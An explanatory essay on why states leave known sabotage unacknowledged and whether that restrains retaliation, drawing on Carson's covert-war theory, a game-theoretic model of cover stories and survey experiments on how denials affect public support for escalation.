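# Implausible deniability: why states leave known sabotage unacknowledged, and whether it restrains retaliation

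## What it means to leave an attack unacknowledged

Sabotage is the deliberate damaging or disabling of someone else's equipment, buildings, networks or supplies. States use it against one another in peacetime as well as in war, and the state responsible often declines to admit it, even when journalists, foreign governments and the public have worked out who did it. States do the same with other operations. Moscow denied that the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014 were Russian, though few observers doubted that they were. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call this position implausible deniability, meaning that the attacker denies the act, or at least does not admit it, although the evidence is public. The term plays on plausible deniability, in which people could reasonably believe the denial.

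A common explanation for refusing to acknowledge an attack is that the refusal makes retaliation less likely. The attacked government may find it easier to hold back if the attacker has not boasted about the attack. The danger is escalation, a response that crosses a threshold the first attack did not, such as an air strike in answer to a cyberattack. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) notes that scholars disagree on whether deniable methods make escalation easier or harder to control. The dispute also bears on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that rival states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

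Sabotage involves an attacker, a target, and third parties, who are all the other governments and publics looking on.

### Hiding the sponsor and hiding the act

Officials use "covert" for actions that hide the sponsor and "clandestine" for actions that hide the act itself. US law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, with the intention that the US role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a guide for members of Congress, contrasts this with the Defense Department's term "clandestine", which typically refers to concealing a tactical activity.

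A bombing in a railway yard can be covert, but it is hardly clandestine, because people notice the explosion even if they don't know who sponsored it. A surprise raid that a government announces the next morning can be clandestine without being covert. An article in the defense publication War on the Rocks notes that leaders often combine the two, though either can occur without the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a companion report to DeVine's, describes clandestine activity as concealing both the operation and its sponsor. That is usually right in practice, since people don't look for the sponsor of an operation they haven't noticed.

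Whether an operation legally counts as a covert action depends on what its planners intend, and leaders can later change their minds about acknowledging it. DeVine counts the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a covert action, yet former officials have openly discussed it as one. Former CIA director William Colby held that planners should assume the US role in any covert action would eventually become public.

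Sabotage is hard to keep clandestine because it leaves damage. But the fact that somebody caused the damage on purpose can stay hidden, because turbines also wear out and warehouses also catch fire by accident.

### What each side can say

After an attack, the attacker can claim it, keep silent, "neither confirm nor deny" it, or deny responsibility. Every response except a claim counts as non-acknowledgment.

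Later evidence can show an outright denial to be false. Officials who refuse to comment avoid that risk, but only if they refuse consistently. If a government denies the operations it did not carry out and declines to comment on the rest, listeners will soon take "no comment" to mean "yes". Cormac and Aldrich cite the State Department lawyer Alexandra Perina's point that each denial makes the next "no comment" sound slightly more like a confirmation. In 2006 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, joked about the inconsistency, telling reporters that the government never commented on intelligence matters except when it wanted to.

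Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, find that states accused of cyber operations typically refuse to comment or issue "non-denial denials", statements that sound like denials without quite rejecting the charge. They argue that this lets a state keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that it was involved. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, study unclaimed coercive attacks, in which the attacker inflicts costs to show its resolve in a dispute. Such an attack can show the attacker's resolve only if the target works out who was responsible, so the attacker may want the target to know even though it does not want to claim the attack.

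Officials can also disclose facts anonymously, which informs the public without requiring the government to confirm them. According to Cormac and Aldrich, unnamed US officials planted press stories about the CIA's drone program in Yemen while the program remained classified.

The target can name the attacker, leave the question open, or call the event an accident. Identifying the attacker is called attribution, which is private while it stays inside governments and public once somebody announces it. Kuehn (2023), writing about cyber operations, treats public attribution as a strategic choice and says governments may well decide against it. One reason, according to Sukin and Hedgecock, is that the proof may reveal how the target detects intrusions, or draw attention to an unpatched software flaw. A government may also prefer not to name an attacker it does not intend to punish.

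Calling the event an accident works only where the damage has an innocent explanation. Officials can blame a fire on wiring, but not a missile crater. The accident story also fails as soon as the attacker claims responsibility. The attacker, however, doesn't need the target's cooperation to deny involvement, and can keep denying it even after the target names the attacker, publishes photographs and expels diplomats.

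### Certainty, publicity and admission

The phrase "everyone knows who did it" conflates how certain the target's government is, how much the public knows, and what officials have admitted. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

In the mid-1960s Britain ran covert operations against Egyptian interests in Yemen. According to Cormac and Aldrich, President Nasser of Egypt was sure enough who was responsible to send the people in charge a Christmas card. Britain still did not acknowledge the campaign. Even when someone claims an attack, the claimant may not be the principal attacker. After the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities, the Houthi movement in Yemen, an ally of Iran, claimed responsibility. Iran denied involvement, but Sukin and Hedgecock cite video evidence against that denial.

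Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish deniability from uncertainty. Uncertainty concerns how confident people are that they have identified the culprit, while deniability concerns whether the attacker has created the political conditions in which it can deny involvement. A government may therefore keep its deniability even when it no longer expects to fool its rival's intelligence service.

British officials made much the same distinction in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if outsiders would at best not suspect Britain and at worst be unable to prove its involvement. An operation was "deniable" if there was some arguable evidence of official involvement but ministers judged it politically feasible to deny complicity, for example in the House of Commons or at the United Nations. Deniability therefore depended on what ministers could get away with saying, whether or not anyone believed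 them. Cormac and Aldrich, who recount this, complain that American officials and scholars have tended to treat "apparent" and "acknowledged" as one condition, although a sponsor can easily be apparent but unacknowledged.

### Common knowledge

An open secret is a widely known fact that no official has admitted. It may not be common knowledge in the sense used in philosophy and game theory, which requires that everyone in a group knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An open secret may meet only the first of these conditions, or perhaps the first two.

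Suppose an employee slips out of the office at three every Friday. The manager has noticed and doesn't much mind. Six colleagues have noticed separately, but none of them can be sure that the manager has. Then, at a team meeting, the employee says, "I leave at three on Fridays." Everyone in the room already knew this, but now they have all seen one another and the manager hear it, and they are waiting for the manager's answer. If the manager says nothing, the colleagues will take the silence as permission, whereas a week earlier they could have assumed the manager hadn't noticed.

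Leaders of a state that has been attacked can have two kinds of reason to retaliate. The first is publicity pressure, which arises because others can see them hold back. Voters may think them weak, and other rivals may feel free to try something similar. The second is the strategic stake, the reason to retaliate that would exist even if nobody else knew of the attack. If sabotage has destroyed a weapons plant, the state has lost the plant whether or not the public finds out, and the attacker may attack another. An attacker that doesn't admit responsibility can hope to reduce the publicity pressure, but it is much harder to see how that would reduce the strategic stake.

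### A fire at a state laboratory

These things can vary independently, as a hypothetical case shows. One night, agents of a rival state set fire to a government laboratory and escape.

| Time | What the target's government believes | What the public believes | What the attacker has said | What the target has said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First night | Probably faulty wiring | Faulty wiring | Nothing | It was an accident |
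| Week 2 | The attacker did it: investigators have found an incendiary device and intercepted a call | Faulty wiring | Nothing | It was an accident |
| Month 2 | The attacker did it | Probably the attacker: a newspaper has printed photographs of the device and named two agents | "We neither confirm nor deny" | The investigation continues |
| Month 4 | The attacker did it | The attacker did it | Outright denial | Names the attacker and publishes its evidence |
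| Month 6 | The attacker did it | The attacker did it | Claims the fire in a televised speech | Repeats the accusation |

In week 2 the target's leaders already face the full strategic stakes but almost no public pressure. They can retaliate, negotiate or do nothing, and hardly anyone outside the two governments can judge their choice. By month 2 people have begun to ask questions, but the leaders can put off a response while the investigation is unfinished. In month 4 they name the attacker, which increases the pressure on them because the public can now see that any failure to respond is a choice.

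Neither column of beliefs changes between month 4 and month 6, but the politics may change a good deal. Opposition politicians can now quote the attacker's own leader. Friendly governments that had been waiting for conclusive proof before imposing sanctions have lost their excuse. The target's leaders may have hoped to let the matter fade, but now they have to respond to a rival who is boasting about the fire on television.

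By month 4, however, the evidence has been on every front page, and people who read the same front page can be fairly sure that others have read it too. The fire may therefore already have been common knowledge, or close enough to it for political purposes. In that case the speech in month 6 does not add common knowledge either. If the speech still matters, it must be for some other reason, perhaps because it ends a pretence that was useful to both governments, or because a boast reveals something about the attacker's intentions that the fire alone did not.

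### Whether the admission still matters

Governments behave as if official confirmation matters, and American courts have accepted the argument. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo detainee wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about a secret prison in Poland where, he said, the agency had held and mistreated him. Unofficial sources had already made the prison's location public. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, but an appeals court reasoned that it did not cover publicly known information and that private contractors could not confirm anything on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court reversed on both points, holding that confirmation by CIA insiders could damage the agency's relations with foreign intelligence services, and that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation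 by the CIA itself, given their central role in the events. Medill on the Hill's *Supreme Court rules government can withhold information about alleged CIA black site* (2022) quotes Justice Stephen Breyer, who accepted that information "that has entered the public domain" can sometimes remain a state secret.

The ruling is only modest evidence about sabotage because it concerned harm to cooperation with partners, and nobody was threatening to retaliate. The test was also lenient, since the detainee's need for the information was not great and the government therefore had to show only a reasonable danger of harm.

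An older court case complicates the idea that an admission adds no information. The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, cites *Afshar v. Department of State* (1983), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that official acknowledgment of a public fact may itself be "new information". That seems right for most real cases, since some doubt nearly always remains and an admission removes it. The laboratory fire in month 6 is the extreme case in which no doubt remains.

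In the extreme case, everyone already assumes they know who carried out an act of sabotage. Does the attacker's admission still change what the target does?

Admission and denial can be studied in several ways. Theorists can work out why an admission might matter to people who already know the facts, and when it should not. In survey experiments, researchers can isolate the effect of an admission by giving two groups the same story, except that the attacker admits the act in one version and denies it in the other, though respondents risk nothing by calling for an air strike. War games and experiments with cadets and officials use participants more like the people who would decide whether to retaliate. Declassified records contain leaders' private reasons for denying their actions, and legal texts help establish whether an admission changes how the target may lawfully respond.

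Only case histories involve actual retaliation and its consequences. They are also the easiest evidence to misread, because attackers choose which attacks to claim. If attackers stay silent mainly when they already expect the target to show restraint, retaliation will tend to be less common after unclaimed attacks even if silence has no effect. The public record of cyber attribution offers many more incidents to search for a pattern, but most of them did far less damage than a fire that burns out a laboratory.

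## Theories of why non-acknowledgment might restrain retaliation

Scholars have proposed five main reasons why a target might be less likely to retaliate if the attacker doesn't admit the attack. People may be unsure who did it. The target's reputation may suffer less if it holds back, and its people may feel less insulted. Its leaders may conclude that the attacker wants to keep the conflict limited. Finally, third parties may remain unconvinced, which makes retaliation harder to justify.

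These mechanisms affect different parts of the target's decision. On a simple view, leaders retaliate when publicity pressure and the strategic stake together outweigh the downsides of retaliating. Publicity pressure is lower if leaders can save face or the insult is smaller. A believable sign that the attacker wants to limit the conflict reduces the strategic stake, which includes the fear of another attack. Skeptical third parties add to the downsides, since a state that strikes back without its allies may face condemnation or have to fight alone. Doubt inside the target country about who was responsible lowers the pressure and adds the risk of hitting the wrong state.

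### Doubt about who did it

In 2000 attackers rammed a boat full of explosives into the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in the Yemeni port of Aden. The US government suspected the terrorist group al Qaeda, but nobody had claimed the attack. Pischedda and colleagues recount that Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided against retaliating because they could not establish with certainty who was responsible.

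Doubt can persist even when the evidence is public. Unless the attacker confesses, the evidence must come from the target's own government or from journalists, and many people trust neither. American officials' mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction gave voters good reason to be suspicious. Other people would rather not believe the evidence, because believing it might mean supporting a war. Both groups can cite the attacker's denial. If leaders want broad support before they use force, a denial that persuades only a minority may be enough to restrain them.

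This mechanism explains little when nobody doubts who carried out the attack. It may also be weakening. Winter-Levy (2019) notes in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* that satellite images, smartphones and private investigators now expose covert operations more often. One group of investigators, Bellingcat, apparently identified the Russian agents who traveled to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. If attackers denied their operations only to create doubt, we would expect fewer denials as exposure becomes more common.

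### Reputation and insult

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a person publicly dared to play cannot really decline; refusing looks much like swerving. The game theorist Barry O'Neill added that an act is a challenge only if the challenger means it as one. Together these ideas suggest why a claim of responsibility might matter even to people who already know who carried out the sabotage.

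Suppose someone finds their tires slashed and is fairly sure which neighbor did it. They can call the police, or fume in private and buy a better lock for the gate. If the neighbor instead slashes the tires at a street party and announces it to the guests, the damage is the same, but everyone there will wait to see what the owner does.

When an attacker claims responsibility, it publicly dares the target to respond, and onlookers treat the response as a test of the target's resolve. If the target does nothing, they may conclude that it gives way under pressure and challenge it themselves. Leaders retaliate to prevent this. If the attacker doesn't claim responsibility, the target can hold back without visibly declining a dare. Its leaders can pretend not to know who was responsible. They can even name the attacker and still treat the attack as a crime to investigate.

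An attacker's silence protects the reputation of a target that does not retaliate only if onlookers think worse of a state for ignoring an openly claimed attack than for ignoring an unclaimed one. But a rival considering its own attack mainly wants to know whether the target retaliates. If the rival knows that the target identified its attacker and did nothing, it can infer that the target may tolerate another attack, whether or not the first attacker claimed responsibility.

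The insult mechanism proposes that non-acknowledgment restrains retaliation by making an attack less humiliating. People feel humiliated when they believe somebody has deliberately lowered their status, and they may then want revenge even if it brings no practical benefit. An attacker who boasts is plainly enjoying the target's humiliation, while one who keeps quiet may seem to care more about the damage than about embarrassing the target. Unlike the reputation mechanism, this one would still apply if no other rival were watching for weakness.

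A transparent lie can also be insulting, since the liar seems to think the audience is foolish enough to believe it. Defenders of the theory reply that anyone sharp enough to see through the denial will also see that it has another purpose, such as letting both sides avoid a confrontation. That is believable for a dull official denial, but less so when a spokesman denies the attack with a smirk.

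In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews of a book on covert warfare, the political scientist Dan Reiter complains that scholars have not explained why the "fig leaf" of official denial matters so much. People also find it easier to get along when they agree to ignore something they all know, and Reiter suggests that a theory of official denial should begin with that more general habit.

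### A signal that the attacker wants limits

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson studies covert military interventions, in which an outside power secretly joins a war. Carson asks why a state would hide an intervention that its main rival will almost certainly detect, and why the rival would then keep the secret.

The leading example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots fought American pilots for two years. American intelligence knew, but neither government said so publicly. An intelligence review in July 1952 estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet personnel were physically involved and concluded that "a de facto air war" existed between the Soviet Union and the United Nations forces.

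Carson argues that both sides wanted to avoid a much larger war and saw two ways they might stumble into one. Hawks at home might force leaders to hit back harder, or each side might misread the other's intentions. Secrecy reduced both risks. Using a theatrical metaphor from the sociologist Erving Goffman, Carson describes governments as acting out a limited war on the "frontstage", where their publics can see them, and moving the most dangerous clashes to the "backstage", where mainly the other governments can. Winter-Levy describes how Nazi Germany tracked Soviet involvement in the Spanish Civil War and adjusted its own covert role to avoid emboldening hawks in Britain and France.

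The American public did not know about the Soviet pilots in Korea, so the case does not directly show that denying an open secret restrains retaliation. Carson extends the theory to open secrets by treating non-acknowledgment as a signal. A successful attacker could gain prestige by taking credit. If it doesn't, the target's leaders may infer that it is giving up that prestige because it does not want the conflict to grow. They then have less reason to strike back to prevent something worse. In reply to reviewers, Carson acknowledges that wide media coverage weakens secrecy's restraining effect but maintains that it does not remove it.

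An attacker may want to appear determined as well as restrained. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo 2017) argues that covert action can make a government's resolve believable because the government spends resources it cannot recover, risks escalation by its rival, and accepts political risks at home. The paper traces these effects in Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, where adversaries and local allies observed the covert aid and drew conclusions about resolve. Winter-Levy quotes Carson's description of the combined message as "moderate resolve and moderate restraint".

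According to the roundtable, Carson's theory correctly explains both the outcome and the process in 12 of 16 interventions. John Schuessler, another reviewer, suspects that much of this success is due to moderate stakes, since the great powers cared enough about these wars to intervene but could accept losing them. He would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks suggests that autocrats may be more willing to take risks and also find it easier to keep secrets. Secrecy and dangerous interventions would then go together even if no leader used secrecy to prevent escalation. Carson replies that the danger also depends on opponents and outside powers, not just on the type of government that intervenes.

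All these cases are interventions in wars already under way. A state that sabotages another in peacetime attacks it directly, and the two states may have no agreed limits that the attacker could uphold by staying silent.

### Cover in the eyes of third parties

On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities, including the world's largest oil-processing plant. TWZ's *Everything You Need To Know About The Attacks On Saudi Arabia's Oil* (2019) put the immediate loss at five percent of global oil production. American and Saudi officials said the evidence pointed to Iran, although the Houthis had claimed responsibility. WFAE's *U.S.-Iran Tensions Rise Over Saudi Attacks* (2019) reported that Iran denied involvement and declared itself ready for "full-fledged war".

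At first the United States seemed ready to strike. President Trump wrote that it was "locked and loaded depending on verification" and was waiting to hear whom the Saudis blamed, according to Democracy Now! A few days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the attack an "act of war". But Trump chose to increase sanctions. PBS's *What attacks on Saudi oil sites mean for the U.S. and Iran* reported that he was cautious about using force and pointedly asked how going into Iraq had worked out.

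In a newspaper article that week, which Pischedda and colleagues quote, Carson argued that a harsh military response would look illegitimate and put allies' support at risk if nobody could definitively attribute the attack to Iran. Iran might therefore do best to leave enough evidence to impress its rivals and enough ambiguity to weaken their response. Similarly, Kirsten Fontenrose said at an Atlantic Council briefing that the administration's biggest challenge would be to convince other countries that the attack had come from Iran.

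The American response fits this theory, but it has other possible explanations. GZERO Media (2019) pointed out that Trump was known for avoiding military action abroad, and that a conflict with Iran would raise oil prices just as his reelection campaign was starting. And the missiles had landed in Saudi Arabia, so American leaders had no attack on their own territory to avenge. Iran's denial was also unusual because the Houthis had claimed the attack, which gave skeptical governments another suspect.

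### Why the target may be surer than its allies

A target has to be fairly sure who carried out a coercive attack to understand it, but third parties have to be less sure if they are to hold the target back from retaliating. Pischedda and colleagues ask how both can be true when everyone has much the same evidence.

One possible answer is that the target has intelligence it cannot share without exposing its sources. But after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, Estonian leaders blamed Russia while officials from other NATO members did not, although the allies shared intelligence closely. In June 2019 the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, but Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient, despite strenuous American efforts to persuade them.

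Another answer is that governments say whatever suits their interests, but this only partly fits how they responded to the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine in 2023. Only Syria and Belarus, both allies of Russia, blamed Ukraine. But Ukraine's four largest aid donors did not say that Russia was responsible, even though saying so would have served their interests.

Pischedda and colleagues propose anger as a further cause. Angry people want someone to blame and tend to feel certain. They examine evidence less carefully and dismiss whatever contradicts their first impression. People in the target country are angrier than onlookers, so they blame the obvious suspect with more confidence.

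To test this, the researchers gave 402 American adults a story about a terrorist attack that killed or injured hundreds of people. Intelligence agencies and the media suspected a fictional group, the Sons of Freedom. Half the participants read that the attack struck their own country and half that it struck a foreign one. The researchers also varied whether the group had claimed the attack. When nobody had claimed it, 51 percent of participants whose own country was attacked blamed the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34 percent of the others. When the group had claimed it, blame did not differ significantly between the two sets of participants. Across claimed and unclaimed attacks, 33 percent of participants whose own country was attacked chose anger as the best description of their feelings, compared with 20 percent of the others. The researchers estimated that anger accounted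 for about a quarter of the difference in blame after the unclaimed attack.

The experiment involved terrorists rather than a state, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone wanted to retaliate. Their result fits well with third-party cover but poorly with the idea that denial creates doubt in the target country. If anger makes people more certain who was responsible, an unclaimed attack may leave the target convinced and furious while its allies ask for more proof. Angry people may also blame a rival for an accident, especially after a fire or equipment failure.

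### When the outcome gives the attacker away

Observers sometimes suspect a government of causing an event simply because it wanted the event to happen. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) models this problem using game theory.

The model has two players, a leader and an audience, which might be voters, a legislature or foreign governments. Some leaders are scrupulous and never act covertly, while others will if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The audience cannot tell which kind it faces but initially thinks the leader is probably scrupulous. The leader privately learns whether open pressure, such as sanctions, would work, and how great the drawbacks of a covert operation would be. The leader then chooses open pressure, covert action, both or neither, and the result the leader wants either happens or doesn't. If the leader acted covertly, evidence comes out with a probability that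 Joseph and Malis call transparency. The audience then rewards or punishes the leader according to what it has seen.

Suppose the result has happened and no evidence has come out. Let *p* be the chance, as the audience first saw it, that the leader would act covertly. Let *a* be the chance of success with covert action, *b* the chance without it, and *t* the transparency. By Bayes' rule, the audience should now put the probability of covert action at

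*p* × *a* × (1 − *t*) ÷ [*p* × *a* × (1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*].

In an invented example, *p* is 30 percent, *a* is 60 percent, *b* is 10 percent and *t* is 20 percent. The audience's suspicion then rises from 30 to about 67 percent, although nobody has found any evidence. If transparency were 80 percent, suspicion would reach only about 34 percent, because evidence of a covert operation would probably have surfaced. An attacker who hides evidence well therefore benefits less from its absence.

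Now suppose the leader also imposed sanctions, and the audience thinks sanctions alone had a 50 percent chance of working. Adding covert action would raise the chance of success to 80 percent. If transparency is 20 percent and leaders who impose sanctions are no more likely than others to act covertly, the audience's suspicion after a success is about 35 percent instead of 67 percent, because the sanctions could also explain the result.

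Joseph and Malis show that when transparency is low, an unscrupulous leader will sometimes apply open pressure that its direct benefits don't justify, only so that the audience might credit the result to that pressure rather than to covert action. This works only because the audience isn't sure whether the pressure is effective. But open pressure also makes the audience more suspicious until the result arrives. As an example, Joseph and Malis cite President Eisenhower, who ended Cuba's sugar quota and broke off diplomatic relations while the CIA was secretly organizing Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Their main case is the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala.

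Punishment in the model means damage to the leader's reputation, such as lost votes or lost cooperation from other governments, rather than retaliation by the target. The model therefore applies most directly to third-party cover. The method also suits some kinds of sabotage better than others. Outsiders may well believe that sanctions explain a factory's missed targets when someone has been supplying it with faulty parts, but nobody will believe that sanctions caused an explosion there. Once deniability has become implausible, this kind of cover story is probably of little further use to the attacker.

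### When a claim changes the decision

This example, again with invented numbers, shows when an admission could change the target's response. Suppose the drawbacks of retaliating add up to 6, and leaders retaliate if publicity pressure plus the strategic stake exceeds that total. The pressure is 2 if only the two governments know who carried out the attack, 5 if newspapers have reported it, and 9 if the attacker has claimed it.

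| What has happened | Publicity pressure | Total with a stake of 0 | Total with a stake of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governments know privately | 2 | 2: no retaliation | 9: retaliation |
| Newspapers report it | 5 | 5: no retaliation | 12: retaliation |
| The attacker claims it | 9 | 9: retaliation | 16: retaliation |

When the stake is 0, leaders retaliate only if the attacker claims responsibility. At a stake of 7 they retaliate in every case, so the attacker gains nothing by keeping quiet.

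If the stake is 1 or less, leaders retaliate only if the attacker claims responsibility. If it is above 1 but no higher than 4, they hold back while the attack is private but retaliate once newspapers report it, even if the attacker stays silent. Above 4, they retaliate even if the public never finds out. With these numbers, implausible deniability prevents retaliation only after attacks that did the target little strategic harm.

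The range widens if silence does more than reduce publicity pressure. If third parties' doubts raise the cost of retaliating from 6 to 8 until the attacker admits the attack, leaders will hold back at stakes up to 3 after newspapers report it. At a stake of 7, they would still retaliate, even in private. A boast might also raise the stake by convincing leaders that more attacks are coming.

### Objections and replies

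O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, argues against Carson and Yarhi-Milo that an unclaimed attack might look weak. Covert action usually requires less of the attacker and carries less risk than open action, so a target might take it as a sign that the attacker isn't very committed. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that the target compares the covert act with what the attacker could realistically have done instead. If open force was not an option, covert action looks bold beside diplomacy or doing nothing. O'Rourke doubts that leaders are often so constrained. In O'Rourke's count of American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, 66 were covert and 6 overt, and in most of the covert cases the United States could have invaded but did not think the stakes justified it.

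The objection matters most to an attacker that wants concessions. An attacker that only wants to destroy a machine can succeed even if it looks half-hearted. Looking half-hearted may even help, since the target has less reason to fear what comes next.

An unclaimed attack may also leave the target unsure what the attacker wants. Pischedda and colleagues reply that the list of plausible culprits is usually short and that the culprit's identity often reveals the demand. A target would infer different grievances from a Russian attack than from an Iranian one. Such inference probably works for broad messages such as "stop helping our enemy", but it works less well when the target needs to know how much it must concede or whether the attacks will stop if it does.

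The signaling theory faces a harder problem, because a state planning a campaign of sabotage has the same reason to deny the first attack as a state that will never attack again. Denial can therefore reassure the target only if the attacker gives something up by denying. Weeks's review suggests that leaders who conceal an attack may look passive to hawkish voters at home. Giving up credit they badly need would be some evidence of restraint. But when the sabotage is an open secret, those voters already know who did it, and the leaders may get the credit anyway. The target can probably learn more from what the attacker hit and what it left alone than from the denial.

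Finally, restraint after one attack may invite another. After the attack on Saudi Arabia, GZERO Media warned that inaction might suggest to Iran and its proxies that they could act freely. The target can avoid inaction by retaliating covertly. Carson argues that recent covert responses between Iran and the United States came across as attempts to calm things down, whereas open responses seemed to invite a wider conflict. A covert response may deter the attacker without publicly challenging it to respond. But it won't deter onlookers who never learn of it, and each side may go on sabotaging the other, in which case non-acknowledgment would have kept each exchange small but increased the number of exchanges.

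### What would count against each theory

All five mechanisms predict less retaliation after unclaimed attacks, so that pattern alone cannot show which of them is right, but their other predictions differ.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Denial makes people less certain who did it, and less willing to retaliate for that reason | Denial has just as much effect on people who remain certain |
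| Reputation | A claim makes people expect more damage to their country's standing if it holds back | People expect the same damage after a denial |
| Insult | People feel more insulted by a claim, and a mocking denial provokes them almost as much | A mocking denial calms people as well as a plain one |
| Signal of limits | Leaders privately cite the attacker's silence as a reason to expect restraint | Leaders' private records show that they ignored the silence or thought it a trick |
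| Third-party cover | Targets hold back more when the allies they need are unconvinced | Targets retaliate just as readily without those allies' support |

The anger explanation predicts that targets will be surer than third parties of who was responsible, even when both have the same information, and that most of this difference will disappear if the saboteur claims responsibility. Joseph and Malis's model predicts that planners will worry most about circumstantial suspicion when they worry least about leaks. It also predicts that open pressure, such as sanctions, will make observers less suspicious after sabotage succeeds. This cover story would backfire if observers took sanctions as a sign that sabotage was also under way and became more suspicious when the rival's program then failed.

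If silence restrains retaliation only by reducing the pressure that publicity creates, it should matter most after minor attacks and very little after attacks that threaten something vital to the target. If a target held back after a devastating unclaimed attack but retaliated after an equally devastating claimed one, that would be evidence that silence also affects what the target has at stake or what it would lose by retaliating.

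## Survey experiments with the public

In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) used three survey experiments with Americans to test whether a denial makes the public less eager to retaliate even when public evidence contradicts it. Respondents read a short news report, labeled as fictional, in which ships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them. The researchers wanted an attack serious enough that some people would favor a military response, but not so serious that nearly everyone would. The report identified the country that appeared to be responsible. About half the respondents, chosen at random, then read that the country's foreign minister had claimed responsibility for the attack, and the others read that the minister had denied any involvement.

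The experiments differed in the suspect and the evidence. In the first, with 954 respondents, independent observers said the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. The second, with 477 respondents, replaced Iran with Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States. The third, with 492 respondents, made Iran the suspect again and added much stronger evidence. Sailors had identified the ships, the US government had released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and news investigations indicated that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack.

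On a scale from "oppose strongly" to "favor strongly", respondents rated four possible American responses: condemning the attacker, imposing sanctions, bombing a military base, and declaring war and invading. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into an index from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more support for escalation. In the first experiment, the average score was nearly 14 points lower after a denial than after a claim. The average rating was 22 percent lower for bombing a base and 19 percent lower for war.

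When the suspect was Qatar, the effect was about 50% larger, at 20 points. In the third experiment it shrank to 3 points, less than a quarter of its size in the first, and missed the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance when they preregistered their test. The denial still produced small but statistically significant drops in support for condemnation and sanctions. For an air strike or war, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

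The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* gives enough detail to calculate each group's average score. The differences below are slightly larger than the headline effects, which adjust for respondents' attitudes.

| Suspect and evidence | Average after a claim | Average after a denial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, observers' reports | 62.4 | 47.7 | 14.7 |
| Qatar, observers' reports | 63.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 |
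| Iran, overwhelming evidence | 67.7 | 64.0 | 3.7 |

Average support for escalation was fairly similar across the groups that read a claim of responsibility. The stronger evidence against Iran raised support by about 5 points among people who read a claim, and by about 16 points among people who read a denial. The comparison is rough, because the samples were separate and ten months apart, but the difference makes sense, since people who have read an admission have little need for further evidence such as satellite images.

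The third experiment's smaller sample doesn't explain the weaker effect. The experiment's 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of less than 1. An effect of 14 points is far outside that range.

The third experiment is therefore the best guide to cases where everyone knows who did it. Describing ships that "looked like" Iranian vessels leaves readers some room for doubt, and Bloch and McManus acknowledge that they said little about who the observers were. But they think the third experiment gave more evidence than is usually available after a real attack. Many real cases probably fall between these two levels of evidence.

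### How much of the effect was doubt

After asking about retaliation, the researchers measured three reactions that might explain the results: how certain respondents were that the named country was responsible, how much they expected America's reputation and deterrence to suffer if it did not respond, and how insulted they felt. In the first experiment, a denial lowered all three. The odds of a respondent choosing a more confident answer about the country's responsibility were about 20 times as high after a claim of responsibility as after a denial. Even in the third experiment, they were about six times as high.

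Bloch and McManus used mediation analysis to estimate how much each belief, such as certainty, contributed to a denial's effect on support for escalation. They first estimated how much a denial changed the belief, then how much support varied with that belief among people who read the same statement. From these estimates, they calculated how much a denial would lower support if it changed only that belief. In the first experiment, certainty accounted for an estimated 4.4 points of the 14.0-point total reduction, or 32 percent.

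The researchers repeated the calculation with different control variables, and again with a method that allows the three beliefs to influence one another. The ranges below cover all three versions.

| Share of the effect | Doubt | Reputation | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, main estimate | 32% | 22% | 10% |
| Iran, range | 21–46% | 18–26% | 6–15% |
| Qatar, main estimate | 60% | 23% | 10% |
| Qatar, range | 46–62% | 16–27% | 2–13% |

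Doubt has the largest share in every version, although the size of that share is uncertain. People seem to have found Qatar's denial easier to believe than Iran's, which would explain why doubt mattered more in the Qatar version. The shares in a row should not be added, because each was calculated for one belief at a time and the beliefs overlap.

These percentages are much less certain than the overall effect of a denial, because the researchers could randomly assign denials but not beliefs. Pischedda and colleagues, who used the same method to study anger, explain that it can mislead if an unmeasured trait affects both the belief and the outcome. For example, people who dread war may oppose an air strike and also be inclined to give Iran the benefit of the doubt. The analysis could then wrongly attribute their opposition to doubt about Iran's responsibility. Researchers can control for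 traits they have measured, such as hawkishness, but unmeasured ones may remain.

The order of the questions creates a similar problem. Respondents said whether they wanted to retaliate before they said how certain they were about the culprit, so someone who had just opposed an air strike might have expressed doubt to justify that answer.

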